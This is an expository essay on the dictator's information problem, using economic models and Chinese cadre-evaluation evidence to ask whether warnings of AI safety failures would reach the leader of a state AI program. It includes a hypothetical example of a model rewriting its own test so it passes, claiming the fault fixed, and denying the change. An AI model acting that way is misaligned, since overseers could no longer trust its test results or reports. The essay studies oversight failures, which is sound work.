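# The Dictator's Information Problem and the Upward Reporting of AI Safety Failures

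## The information problem and the question for AI

The dictator's information problem is the difficulty a ruler has in learning the truth from subordinates whose careers or safety depend on pleasing him. The first people to know about a failure are often the ones he would blame for it. Every head of government relies on reports from below, and every bureaucracy makes them look a little better than the facts, but a ruler without a free press, independent courts or competitive elections has few ways to find out by how much.

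The same problem would arise in a state AI program, meaning an advanced AI project that is run by a government or answers directly to one. Suppose an engineer in such a program sees a model deceive its testers. Does the head of state hear of it, and in what form? The form matters nearly as much as whether the news arrives at all, because a report can reach the leader and leave him no better informed.

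### Two problems under one name

Scholars usually discuss rulers' ignorance as the "dictator's dilemma", a term they use for two different things. The economist Ronald Wintrobe made it famous with *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), which applied it to public opinion. People who fear a ruler hide their dislike of him, so the more he frightens them, the less he knows about how much support he has, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Wintrobe (2001) later called this insecurity the starting point of his analysis of dictatorship.

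The standard illustration is Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania. In late 1989 he condemned unrest in the city of Timişoara from a balcony in Bucharest, before a crowd that Party officials had hastily assembled. He evidently expected cheers, but the crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) begin *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* with that scene and then ask whether Wintrobe's conclusion follows from it. Repression deprives a ruler of information, but it also makes it easier for him to call out the security forces, so the answer depends on which effect is larger.

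Their model has a ruler and an opposition, and neither knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see one public signal, which can be pictured as the noise of a crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers, while an unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression. If both sides initially believe the ruler is popular with probability p, then after cheers they believe it with probability p / (p + (1 − p)q). The opposition then challenges him if the probability that he is unpopular exceeds k, the cost of a challenge when holding power is worth 1.

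As an invented example, let p and k both be 0.4. In a mild regime, where q is 0.2, cheers raise the chance that the ruler is popular to about 77 percent, so the opposition stays at home and he does not need to mobilize. In a harsh regime, where q is 0.8, the same cheers raise it only to about 45 percent, and the opposition will move unless he mobilizes. He must either mobilize, perhaps unnecessarily, or bet his rule on a 45 percent chance that the applause was sincere. The cheers are the same in both regimes, but the opposition believes them less in the harsh one. Gehlbach and colleagues therefore conclude that the dilemma is "substantially a problem of the opposition's beliefs", as well as the dictator's.

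They also find that a ruler can partly solve this problem by holding elections that are competitive enough to carry some information but slightly rigged. Winning such an election discourages challengers. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), adds that managing information in this way can leave room for more repression.

None of this helps the engineer much. In Wintrobe's dilemma, the truth is spread among millions of people, and the opposition knows as little of it as the ruler does. The engineer already has an early warning, which is private knowledge that a project is going wrong before her superiors can see the result, and the only question is whether she and the people above her pass it on. An election would not reveal it. If managed elections do allow a ruler to be more repressive, they might even discourage reporting, because officials would have more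 to fear, though this is an inference from a model that does not include officials.

The term dictator's information problem refers to this trouble inside the hierarchy. A short GZERO Media (2023) commentary on Russia, China and Iran distinguishes it from the problem of knowing public opinion. The rulers of those countries cannot tell what their people think, and Beijing failed to foresee the street protests against its zero-COVID policy in the autumn of 2022. Separately, they cannot tell which subordinates to trust or whether anyone has carried out their orders. Other writers combine the two problems. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, credits the phrase to Wintrobe but applies it to advisers who are afraid to bring the dictator bad news, and counts Ceauşescu's fall among the examples. The balcony scene probably involved both a public that had hidden its opinion and a staff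 that either did not know or did not tell him.

### What the engineer would have seen

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then from practice on tasks, and that can write, reason, program and operate other software. Developers find out what a model does largely by testing it, because they do not write out its behavior line by line, so how it behaves during tests matters a great deal.

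Alarming model behavior is conduct by an AI system, such as deceiving testers or acting outside its permissions, that suggests its developers may not be able to control it. In a hypothetical example, engineers ask a model to repair a faulty program and set up an automatic test to check the repair. The model rewrites the test so that anything passes, then reports that the fault is gone. When an engineer asks whether it touched the test, it answers no, although the log of its actions shows that it did.

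The faulty program is trivial, but the false answer matters more because the same developers rely on the model's answers and test results when they decide whether it is safe to use. At worst, such conduct is an early sign of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It may also be a by-product of clumsy training that further work would remove. The engineer cannot tell which it is from a single log file, and that uncertainty gives everyone who would rather not report the conduct a respectable reason to wait.

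### From the log file to the leader

Take a program housed in a research institute under a ministry. For the head of state to act on what the log shows, seven things have to happen in order:

1. The engineer notices. Somebody has to read the log, and a model that passes its tests gives nobody much reason to.
2. She believes it. She has to conclude that the behavior is real and serious, rather than a fault in the test.
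3. She tells the team leader, whose deadline it threatens.
4. The team leader tells the head of the institute.
5. The institute tells the ministry, which pays for the work and may have promised results.
6. The ministry tells the leader.
7. The leader believes the report.

Passing information from lower to higher levels like this is called upward reporting. Small losses at each link compound. If each of the seven links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the warning would get through about 48 percent of the time. At eight times in ten, it would get through about 21 percent of the time. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real institution. The links are surely not independent, because an institute that punished the last person to report a problem has weakened several links at once. A ruler may also have a bypass channel, which is any route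 by which information reaches the top without passing through the officials it concerns. A good one would let the warning skip the middle links.

The message can also reach the top but lose its meaning on the way. Suppose the engineer writes that the model altered its own test and denied having done so. The team leader reports that an evaluation showed irregularities, which are under investigation. The institute then reports in its quarterly summary that staff have strengthened evaluation procedures. Each version is true, so an inspector could not point to a lie. The leader has, in a sense, heard of the incident, but he would have no reason to ask about it.

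In China, the ministry might be especially poor at passing such reports upward. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and whether AI-generated content obeys state content rules, and pay less attention to the possibility that advanced systems could escape human control. An official used to looking for politically sensitive text may not know what to do with a log showing a rewritten test. Even if the report reaches the ruler, he may not believe it. A ruler who has learned to distrust flattering reports can also doubt alarming ones, since a rival of the institute would have every reason to send him one.

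### Who builds frontier AI in China

China has no single state AI program of this kind in public view. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records, updated to November 2025, from the registry where developers must file generative AI models before offering them to the public. Private companies had dominated both building and deploying models since 2023. State actors were becoming more active but remained secondary. Among telecom operators, China Mobile had three models and China Telecom had five, while Inspur, an IT conglomerate that Qian also counts as state-owned, had seven. Most universities and public institutes were building specialized tools, such as a model for civil engineers, but a few, including Shanghai AI Lab, were building general-purpose systems.

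The leading companies are roughly divided between established platforms and newer challengers. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent are established platforms with their own frontier models. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of share registers by the corporate-data firm WireScreen, identifies five independent developers as the leading challengers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. The newsletter Tech Buzz China counts ten active frontier labs in total. None of WireScreen's five began as a state-owned company, but state money came later, often indirectly. Moonshot has no government bodies among its direct shareholders, but WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of its Beijing company to eighteen government bodies through funds and partnerships.

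DeepSeek shows how fast the mix of state and private ownership can change. In August 2026 WireScreen put the state's share at 0.28 percent and that of the founder, Liang Wenfeng, at 81.6 percent. A second funding round then raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion. State investors supplied about 27 percent of it, compared with 2 percent of the first round, according to the business news site 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), published by a Hangzhou news site, reports that the new investors put their capital into a holding partnership and received no votes. WireScreen describes the small stake of a national AI fund that joined the first round as the only outside stake with votes.

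So an engineer at DeepSeek who saw a model rewrite its test would have far fewer levels to report through. Liang controls the company and could stop the work himself, but he might not want to. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The government would be outside this reporting chain and would learn only what the company or government inspectors told it.

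A state AI program is therefore hypothetical. The center, meaning the top Party and government leadership in Beijing, would have to take over a company, merge several, or build up a state laboratory until it matched them. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) gives reasons both to take the idea seriously and to doubt it. Beijing has the legal means to compel its firms, and under the current Five-Year Plan, Party organs are to take "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. But Lin mainly argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. More than thirty provincial governments are backing their own favored companies, often at odds with national priorities, and Beijing struggles to impose order on them. A secret program could also exist without appearing in Qian's registry, which leaves out military projects and anything else not open to the public.

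Direct evidence on how a warning would travel in such a program is scarce, which is unsurprising because the program may not exist. Evidence is thin even for existing Chinese AI. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, found that the sources on China describe mandates for coordination more fully than cases where somebody raised a challenge, got a reasoned answer and saw a correction follow. Most of what researchers know about the seven links comes from other fields, including harvest statistics, industrial accidents and disease outbreaks.

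### Why silence would be dangerous

A leader can stop a dangerous AI model only if he hears about the danger. In a private company, several people might stop it, and outsiders might force them to. In a state program, the decision could rest with one leader, and a falsely reassuring summary would do more harm than no summary because it would lead him to expand the project. If he did order a halt, he would depend on the officials who wrote the summary to tell him whether the laboratory had obeyed.

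AI also lacks a check that eventually exposes other falsified reports. An empty granary reveals that grain figures were inflated. A model that deceives its testers produces the good test results that everyone up the chain hopes to see, and there may be no evidence of the deception until the model is in wide use.

Delay also makes the report harder to send. Putkaradze assumes that advisers' deception almost never shrinks, because an adviser who turned honest would make the country look suddenly worse and would have to explain the drop without admitting to the earlier lie. The exception is a lie small enough to be hidden by ordinary fluctuations. An institute that certified its model in March would face the same problem in June if the log showed that the model had been rewriting its tests since the winter. It could not report this accurately without admitting that the certification was wrong.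 The engineer's warning harms the institute least in the first days, when her evidence is one log file and a colleague can still plausibly call it a bug.

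## When a subordinate reports bad news: the models

The engineer with one alarming log file has to weigh what it would cost her to report it now against what it might cost her later to have kept quiet. A simple rule can stand for that choice. It is a simplification devised for this reference and not a result from the literature, though one published model comes close to it. She reports when

r + q·d·P > c

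- r is the reward for reporting, which might be a bonus, some credit or only a clear conscience.
- q is the chance that the alarm is real.
- d is the chance that, if it is real, somebody later traces the silence to her.
- P is the penalty for concealment.
- c is the cost of reporting, such as an angry team leader, a missed deadline or, for Chinese officials, a missed career target.

The product q·d·P is the penalty she expects for saying nothing, because she is punished only if the hazard was real and somebody finds out that she knew. With r = 2, c = 10, P = 100 and d = 0.5, if she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the alarm is real, the left side is 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, which is less than 10, so she stays silent. At 30 percent it is 2 + 15 = 17, so she reports. She reports once q exceeds (c − r)/(d·P), which is 16 percent here.

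The ruler would probably prefer a lower threshold. If one alarm in twenty is real and a real one could ruin the program, he wants to hear all twenty, but with these numbers he hears none. Doubling the penalty to 200 would lower her threshold to 8 percent. But if the chance of tracing her silence fell from 0.5 to 0.1, she would stay quiet under the original penalty until she was 80 percent sure the alarm was real.

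Frightening people is also different from raising P, which counts only the extra punishment for hiding the problem. A ruler who dismisses everyone connected with a failed project, whether or not they spoke up, sets P near zero and c very high. Companies in countries with working courts face a penalty aimed more precisely at concealment. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm that investors can sue for failing to disclose bad news, and find that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information out. Investors have their own reasons to look for concealment, while a ruler has to find it through the same officials who report to him.

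The rule assumes that only the engineer knew, but usually others did too. Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026), in *The Honesty Penalty*, tested what happens when colleagues share responsibility. A manager chose between an ambitious project and a safe one, and two workers each learned privately whether they had made a mistake. Any mistake would make the ambitious project fail, so a worker who admitted a mistake let the manager switch to the safe one and raised everyone's earnings, including her own. The manager could then cut the workers' pay.

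Workers hid 34 percent of their mistakes in one experiment and 43 percent in another. In the first, managers deducted more from workers who disclosed a mistake than from those who concealed it, so workers had a financial reason to let a teammate speak instead. The deductions alone were too small to explain the silence, and Sloof and colleagues suspect that people were also protecting their image. The researchers had expected workers to hide more when a mistake cost more, but the size of the loss made no difference in the laboratory. The amount of hiding is more striking because participants were playing for modest sums and had no careers at risk.

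### Six desks

Suppose the subordinate reports bad news, and her report must pass through six officials to reach the ruler. Losses compound as they did along the seven links, so if each official passes on 80 percent of bad news, 26 percent of it reaches the ruler. If each passes on 95 percent, 74 percent reaches the ruler.

The ruler, though, mostly hears nothing and has to interpret that silence. Suppose he initially believes there is a hazard with probability h, say 10 percent, that nobody reports a hazard that does not exist, and that a share s of true warnings gets through. After hearing nothing, his belief should be h(1 − s) / (h(1 − s) + 1 − h).

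| Chain | Share of warnings that arrive | Chance of a hazard after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever gets through | 0% | 10% |
| Six desks at 80% | 26% | 7.6% |
| Two desks at 80% | 64% | 3.8% |
| Six desks at 95% | 74% | 2.9% |

If a report must pass through six desks and each passes on 80 percent of bad news, the ruler learns almost nothing from silence. Cutting the chain to two desks, without making anyone more honest, brings him most of the way to what he would learn from six very reliable desks, which is why rulers put so much effort into shortening it. He can also misjudge his officials. If he believes that each desk passes on 95 percent of bad news when the true figure is 80, then when he hears nothing he will think the chance of a hazard is about 1 in 35 when it is about 1 in 13.

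These figures assume that each desk decides independently whether to pass a warning on. If all six always made the same decision and passed warnings on 80 percent of the time, 80 percent of warnings would arrive, not 26 percent. Real offices fall between these two cases.

Two economists explained how a hierarchy can lose information even when nobody in it sets out to lie. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Gordon Tullock argued that people at the top of a large organization cannot learn everything that people at the bottom know, so officials at each level have to condense what they receive, and in doing so decide what matters. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs imagined a seven-level hierarchy in which each official passes up half of what reaches him. After six cuts, the official at the top receives one sixty-fourth of the original information, less than 2 percent.

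Most of the information lost as reports move up is detail that the top does not need, but officials in Downs's model also play up whatever reflects well on them and play down the rest. He thought that superiors could partly correct for this, since many of them once held the jobs below and remember how they wrote their reports. A minister who knows that institutes overstate their progress by a fifth can discount their figures accordingly, but he cannot correct for an omission this way because there is no figure to discount.

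A weakness of both this account and the six-desk arithmetic is the assumption that every desk distorts reports in the same direction. An official who would gain from an institute's embarrassment will pass its bad news up at once, perhaps with additions. Tullock and Downs also say less about whether a superior could simply pay people to bring him bad news, a question central to later economists' work.

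### Paying for an early warning

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) shows that a superior can get a subordinate to report bad news. The pay this requires depends on what the superior does with the news. In the model, a superior hires a manager to run a project. The manager chooses whether to work hard, which the superior cannot see, then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed and makes a report. Hard work makes good prospects more likely, and the manager's pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

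Suppose first that the superior cannot interfere with the project. He pays a bonus for success and the minimum for failure, and ignores the report when setting pay. The manager then has no reason to lie, so the superior doesn't have to pay extra for an early warning. He can also profit from the warning, for instance by buying a rival technology in case the project fails, because the project still runs to its end and its result is still evidence of how hard the manager worked.

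When a superior cancels a project after a bad report, nobody can learn whether it would have failed or whether the manager had been idle. If the superior pays for honest bad news, he also rewards some idleness, so he has to offer a larger bonus for success to keep people working. Levitt and Snyder find that the best contract pays most for success, less for a cancelled project, and least for a project that went ahead on a favorable report and then failed.

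An example with numbers invented to fit their formulas shows roughly how much extra pay is involved. A project earns 30 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so a project with less than an even chance of success loses money on average. If the manager is idle, his project's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If he is diligent, the likelihood of each chance is proportional to its size, and the average chance is 67 percent. The effort of being diligent is as bad for him as losing 1 in pay. The table gives his pay above the minimum.

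| Arrangement | Pay for success | Pay if cancelled | Average pay | Average return before pay | Left for the superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent manager, no cancellation | 6 | none | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Diligent manager, superior cancels everything below 50% | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 4 |
| Diligent manager, superior cancels only below 25% | 7.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Flat pay, idle manager, superior cancels everything below 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

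Hearing the truth and acting on all of it raises the return on projects by 2.5 and the pay bill by 4.5. The superior does better if he promises in advance to let some bad projects run, which is one of the main results in Levitt and Snyder's paper. The last row is based on a remark they make in passing. A manager on a flat salary gains nothing by hiding bad news, so he may as well tell the truth, but he also has no reason to work hard. With these numbers, a flat salary is the superior's best option.

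This no longer holds when effort matters more. If success were worth 90, flat pay would leave the superior with about 34. A diligent manager and no warnings would leave him with 46, slightly more than the 45.8 he would get by hearing every warning and cancelling every losing project, so he would prefer not to be warned.

A promise to leave some bad projects alone is hard for any superior to keep, because he must keep it just after learning that a project will probably lose money. It is harder still for an autocrat. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin 2024) argues that rulers who face fewer constraints are less able to commit themselves to any course of action. So the second row of the table probably describes a dictator better than the third, and he may have to choose between effort and honesty from his subordinates.

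The manager in this model follows nearly the same rule as the engineer. He asks for cancellation when the pay for a cancelled project exceeds what he expects to earn by continuing. Here r is the pay for a cancelled project, c is the success bonus he gives up, and P is the gap between that bonus and the pay for failure. The term d equals 1 because everyone eventually sees whether the project failed.

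That last assumption limits the model most. If a bad project never visibly fails, the manager in the second row who keeps quiet collects 12 instead of 6, so the scheme pays him to stay silent. An AI model that deceives its testers could put its developers in that position. The floor under pay also fits dictatorships poorly, because an official there can lose his freedom for failing. By the model's logic, a ruler who can punish harshly could get honest reports with smaller rewards, as long as he reliably spared those who came forward. Judging by the history of purges, officials probably would not count on being spared.

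Levitt and Snyder also point out that bad news is easier to get from people who did not cause it, which is an argument for hiring outside auditors. An auditor who has overlooked a fraud loses that advantage, since reporting it would expose his own mistake. They describe most police departments as close to the opposite. Officers have wide discretion, deal only with their direct superiors, and face severe punishment when a problem comes to light. Levitt and Snyder think this almost guarantees that bad news stays at the bottom. In their view police chiefs may not lose much by that, but an AI laboratory run the same way would lose more.

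### Telling the boss what he already thinks

In these models the superior eventually learns how things turned out. Real superiors often do not, or learn only after they have decided on promotions, so they have little to judge a report by except their own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) models a boss who wants to know some quantity, has a rough idea of it himself, and pays a worker to find out more. With no better measure, the boss rewards the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the worker gains by finding out what the boss thinks.

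Suppose the head of an institute believes that the danger from a new model is about 2 on a scale of 10, but an engineer's tests point to 8. If he rates her by how close her answer is to his estimate, and she knows that estimate, she gets the best rating by reporting 2. This can happen even if he isn't vain and she isn't cowardly. He may sincerely want the right answer and penalize an 8 because a careless engineer would also report a number far from his.

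Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that fear of conformity pushes decisions up to the boss. The first conclusion matches the flat salary in the table, although the reasoning is different. The second is hard to apply to a dictatorship, where the ruler already makes most of the decisions and his opinions are better known than anyone else's.

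Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can avoid this conflict by getting the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. This is a real objection to Prendergast's model as a theory of firms. Such a contract is less useful to a dictator, because it works only if the worker believes the other side will honor it, and no court will enforce it against a dictator.

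In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide his opinion until the report is in and keep his subordinates from comparing notes. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, observes that real bosses surrounded by yes-men do the reverse and make their views plain. Hanson's explanation is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. A manager whose people contradict him looks incompetent, so he makes sure they know what to say while appearing to welcome dissent. His superior may prefer not to look closely, perhaps because he appointed the manager.

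This extends Prendergast's mechanism to the whole chain of command and explains why officials in the middle can be worse at passing on bad news than the people at either end. The engineer knows the facts and the ruler may want them, but the officials between them answer to people both above and below. Competition for promotion adds to the pressure. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find that rivals for promotion agree too much with a supervisor who has strong prior views, particularly when little further information will arrive.

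Concern for reputation can silence people even when the facts later come out. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) studies experts who want to look well informed and whose audience compares their advice with what then happens. Such an expert is tempted to give the advice a better-informed person would probably have given, whatever her own evidence suggests. If almost everyone thinks a system is safe, an engineer whose test suggests otherwise has to consider that a good engineer would probably not have got that result.

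A good reputation can make an agent more likely to hide bad news. In *A Dynamic Model of Censorship* (Sun 2019), an agent can hide bad news from an evaluator at some cost, and does so only when it would keep her in the job a good deal longer. When a single piece of bad news would be conclusive against her, she always hides it as long as the evaluator thinks highly enough of her. Once his opinion has fallen far enough, she hides it only some of the time or not at all. If that holds for laboratories, the ruler should worry most about silence from the institute he trusts most.

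Prendergast's mechanism requires a boss who already has an opinion. If he has never thought about a hazard, the engineer has no view of his to agree with, so her silence must have another cause, such as the deadline. The mechanism is also weaker for hazards that soon become visible, because the boss can wait and judge her report by what happens.

### The people nearest the ruler

The models so far take the ruler's subordinates as given, but in practice he picks at least those closest to him. Egorov and Sonin have studied why he might pick badly for about twenty years. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) gives the later and fuller version of their theory.

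A leader is vulnerable to a challenger with probability v. He can take an expensive precaution, which always saves him, or do nothing, which is fatal if he is vulnerable. He relies on a lieutenant to tell him whether he is in danger. Every lieutenant notices real danger, but more competent ones raise fewer false alarms. A lieutenant with competence θ = 1 raises none, and one with θ = 0 always sees danger.

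The lieutenant earns a wage w for loyalty. He can also see danger and tell the leader that all is well. If the leader then falls, the new ruler rewards him with R, and if the leader turns out to have been safe all along, he suffers a punishment π. He betrays the leader when

R > w + (1 − θ) · ((1 − v)/v) · (w + π)

With v = 0.2, w = 1 and π = 9, again invented figures, a perfectly competent lieutenant betrays for any reward above 1, one with θ at 0.5 needs more than 21, and one who knows nothing needs more than 41. The competent lieutenant accepts the smallest reward because the danger he sees is always real, so his lie is certain to bring the leader down and leave nobody to punish him. When the half-competent lieutenant sees a sign of danger, it is right only one time in three, so he risks betraying a leader who survives and punishes him.

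A leader who would lose little by falling can appoint able advisers, while one who expects his successor to kill him will choose dull and loyal ones. Repression lowers the chance of a challenge in the near future, but it gives a victorious challenger reason to fear the fallen leader and deal with him harshly. So a leader who represses has more to lose, appoints less able advisers, and makes worse decisions. The pressure to choose loyalty is weaker where fallen leaders survive, as they often did in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held the post more than once.

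Egorov and Sonin acknowledge exceptions, such as Francisco Franco, who brought in capable economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, some two decades into his rule. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of them called the original version of the theory, a paper on dictators and their viziers, a "toy model" and added that such models are often no use for precise estimates. In their 2024 chapter, they warn against reading a two-player game as a description of a real dictatorship, but they also say that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule.

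The equations support a narrower claim than the vacuum. In the model, a less competent lieutenant makes the leader more likely to survive any given challenge, because he is harder to bribe. But he also raises too many alarms, which lead the leader to take needless precautions. This is nearly the reverse of the engineer's problem. The lieutenant also loses nothing by raising an alarm, whereas a minister who reports trouble in his own program has a great deal to lose. And the lie in the model is treason, while the engineer's superiors have no challenger in mind and want to keep their jobs under the present ruler.

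The ruler's difficulty in interpreting the reports he receives carries over to AI safety. If the advisers he chose for loyalty cannot tell a serious technical warning from a trivial one, they will present both to him in the same way. Gehlbach, one of the political scientists who modeled the dictator's dilemma, credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. He has previewed a newer theory, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to seize power. That theory fits a general better than an engineer, although the head of a powerful enough AI program might eventually be in a similar position.

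### Distortion that builds up

All of these models concern a single report or a single appointment. Putkaradze, whose assumption that advisers' deception almost never shrinks came up earlier, asks what happens when the reporting goes on for years. His ruler has a target, such as a grain harvest, and corrects course in proportion to the gap he sees. The equation for the true gap v is

dv = α(−v + e)dt + σdW

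Here e is the part of the gap that advisers conceal, α is how strongly the ruler reacts, and σdW stands for random shocks such as bad weather. The ruler sees only v − e.

If the harvest is 10 short and officials hide 4, the dictator sees a shortfall of 6 and sends enough tractors for 6. As the harvest improves, he keeps correcting until the reported shortfall is zero. He then stops, though the harvest is still short by the 4 that officials hid. If a drought leads them to hide a little more, he stops correcting at an even lower harvest.

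In the model, the ruler has good control for some months or a year, and then control declines for many years. Throughout the decline he believes that the government is doing reasonably well, if not perfectly. This pattern depends on the random shocks, because without them he could keep some areas under control for a long time. The instability remains even if the ruler also reacts to how fast the gap is changing and how long it has lasted.

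Putkaradze fits the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The series is short, and the state was forcing peasants into collective farms during those years, which was another reason for bad harvests. A good fit is not enough to separate the effects of collectivization from those of false reporting. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that deception does not shrink. When he relaxes that assumption for small lies, the system is more stable.

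The model also requires a target and an ongoing measurement, so it best describes deception such as false harvest figures. An engineer's warning is a single event with no target, and an institute can hide it without changing any number the ruler already receives.

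## How Chinese officials are graded and how figures are falsified

A county leader in China answers to superiors who seldom visit his county and know it largely through figures his own staff compile. Under the cadre evaluation system, superiors score cadres (officials and managers in Party, government and state institutions) against targets and use the scores to help decide promotions, bonuses and punishments. Cadres therefore have a motive to distort their reports and some power to do it. Researchers have estimated how much subordinates mislead their superiors by comparing some of these reports with evidence the cadres do not control.

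### Targets tighten on the way down

China has five tiers of government: the center, provinces, prefecture-level cities, counties and townships. Every March the center announces how fast it wants the national economy to grow. Most provinces respond with a higher target of their own, and many cities then choose one above their province's, according to *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

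Suppose the national growth target is 5 percent and each tier adds half a point, so the province aims for 5.5 percent, the city for 6 and the county for 6.5. If every county grew by exactly 5 percent, the country would meet its target, but every province, city and county would miss its own.

Local leaders raise the targets they pass down both to be sure of meeting their superiors' expectations and to push subordinates to exceed them, according to slides from Brookings (2025). *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) models the system as a contest among subordinates, in which a high target also shows them how much their superior cares about growth. The model predicts that targets will rise at each step down the hierarchy, as they do in China.

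Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) find in *Taming Cycles* that local targets rise quickly in booms but fall slowly in slowdowns, which has put local governments under more pressure since about 2010. When a region falls short, its government builds more infrastructure, sells more land and borrows more to close the gap. So an official who can't reach a target by ordinary means can reach it wastefully instead of falsifying figures.

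### What the contract contains

Maria Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003) draws on about 150 interviews from the late 1990s with cadres and entrepreneurs in twelve counties, all in prosperous coastal provinces. Edin found that the Party secretary and the head of each township signed performance contracts with the county. Separate contracts covered fields such as industry, farming, tax collection, family planning and public order, and the signatory was personally responsible for the result. One Shandong township's 1997 industrial contract called for output worth 700 million yuan, sales of 830 million, profits of 54 million and the completion of two named factory projects.

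The contracts ranked these targets. Ordinary targets, which scholars usually call soft, counted least. Hard targets, mostly economic ones such as output and tax revenue, counted heavily toward bonuses and rankings. Veto targets ranked highest, and failing one cancelled all other achievements in a cadre's evaluation for the year. Family planning and public order were veto targets everywhere Edin went. One contract set a quota of ten births per thousand people, so a township that exceeded it could lose the credit for a record year in industry.

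In one Zhejiang county, the public-order veto applied if somebody embezzled more than 200,000 yuan, if violence caused a death, or if more than fifty people gathered to demonstrate. Counties could also add their own vetoes. Another Zhejiang county made cremation a veto target to keep graves off productive land. Zhao (2016), of the Chinese cabinet's research center, described township governments as under inspection all year and counted twenty that faced a veto over family planning.

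Under an ordinary target, c, the cost of reporting in the engineer's rule, rises a little with each piece of bad news, but under a veto target it stays small up to a threshold and then jumps. If the threshold is fifty demonstrators, a township secretary loses almost nothing by reporting a crowd of fifty, but reporting one more can void his evaluation for the year.

At the end of the year the county added up the scores and ranked its townships and their leaders. All state cadres in a middling township in southern Jiangsu got a bonus of 4,600 yuan for 1995, while the leaders of the top township in the same county got 8,580. One county praised the top 15 percent of its cadres and shamed the bottom 5 percent at a large public meeting. Leaders who ranked high had a better chance of promotion, sometimes to a county post they held alongside their township one. Edin had no statistics on how much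 better their chances were.

Officials tended to neglect work that was not in their contracts. Smith's *Political Machinations in a Rural County* (2009), a study of a county in Anhui between 2004 and 2008, found that the county government took up a policy wholeheartedly only if the policy mattered in the annual assessment, brought in revenue and benefited cadres financially. A safety concern outside the contract would meet none of these conditions.

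Most of the pressure from evaluation falls on leaders. Zhen Wang interviewed officials in four provinces for *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* (2018) and found that ordinary staff saw evaluation as a formality that required little more than a daily log, but one township head said it was "almost killing cadres". An engineer in a state laboratory would probably be in the same position as the ordinary staff, while the head of her institute would have signed for the results.

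### Does growth win promotion?

Scholars have debated for two decades whether good economic figures advance an official's career. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, studied the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995. They found that leaders were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts when their province's economy did better. This became the standard evidence that China promotes officials on merit, measured by economic growth.

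By contrast, *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found no evidence that strong growth earned officials a higher rank in the Central Committee, the body of a few hundred senior Party members, at any Party congress of the reform era. Ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected mattered instead.

Both results could be right, because they concern different outcomes and partly different years. Growth might have helped a governor keep his job without raising his place in the Party's inner ranking. But *Meritocracy or Patronage*, which covers provincial officials from 1978 to 2020, also finds that economic performance did not improve their chances of promotion, while having worked with central leaders did.

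The evidence on lower levels of government is also divided. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) concluded that growth affected careers more clearly there, though the reward was not always promotion. Wiebe, in *Essays in Chinese political economy*, found no such effect among the leaders of prefectures, the tier just below the province. He then re-examined the earlier studies in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021).

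In *The Limits of Meritocracy* (2019), Serrato, Wang and Zhang compared mayors' own reports of how well they enforced the one-child policy with a measure the mayors could not manipulate. The reported figure predicted promotion, but the other measure did not. Serrato and colleagues conclude that the government meant to promote able people but underestimated how hard it was to verify mayors' results.

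Officials have reason to exaggerate growth as long as it might matter to their superiors, even if they do not know who is right in this dispute. An official who is unsure what his superiors reward has good reason to make every figure look strong, especially if he thinks missing a target will hurt him more than beating it will help.

### Comparing the figures with something else

In March 2007 Li Keqiang, who then ran Liaoning province and later became premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made" and "for reference only". He preferred to watch electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so somebody loses money if either figure is wrong.

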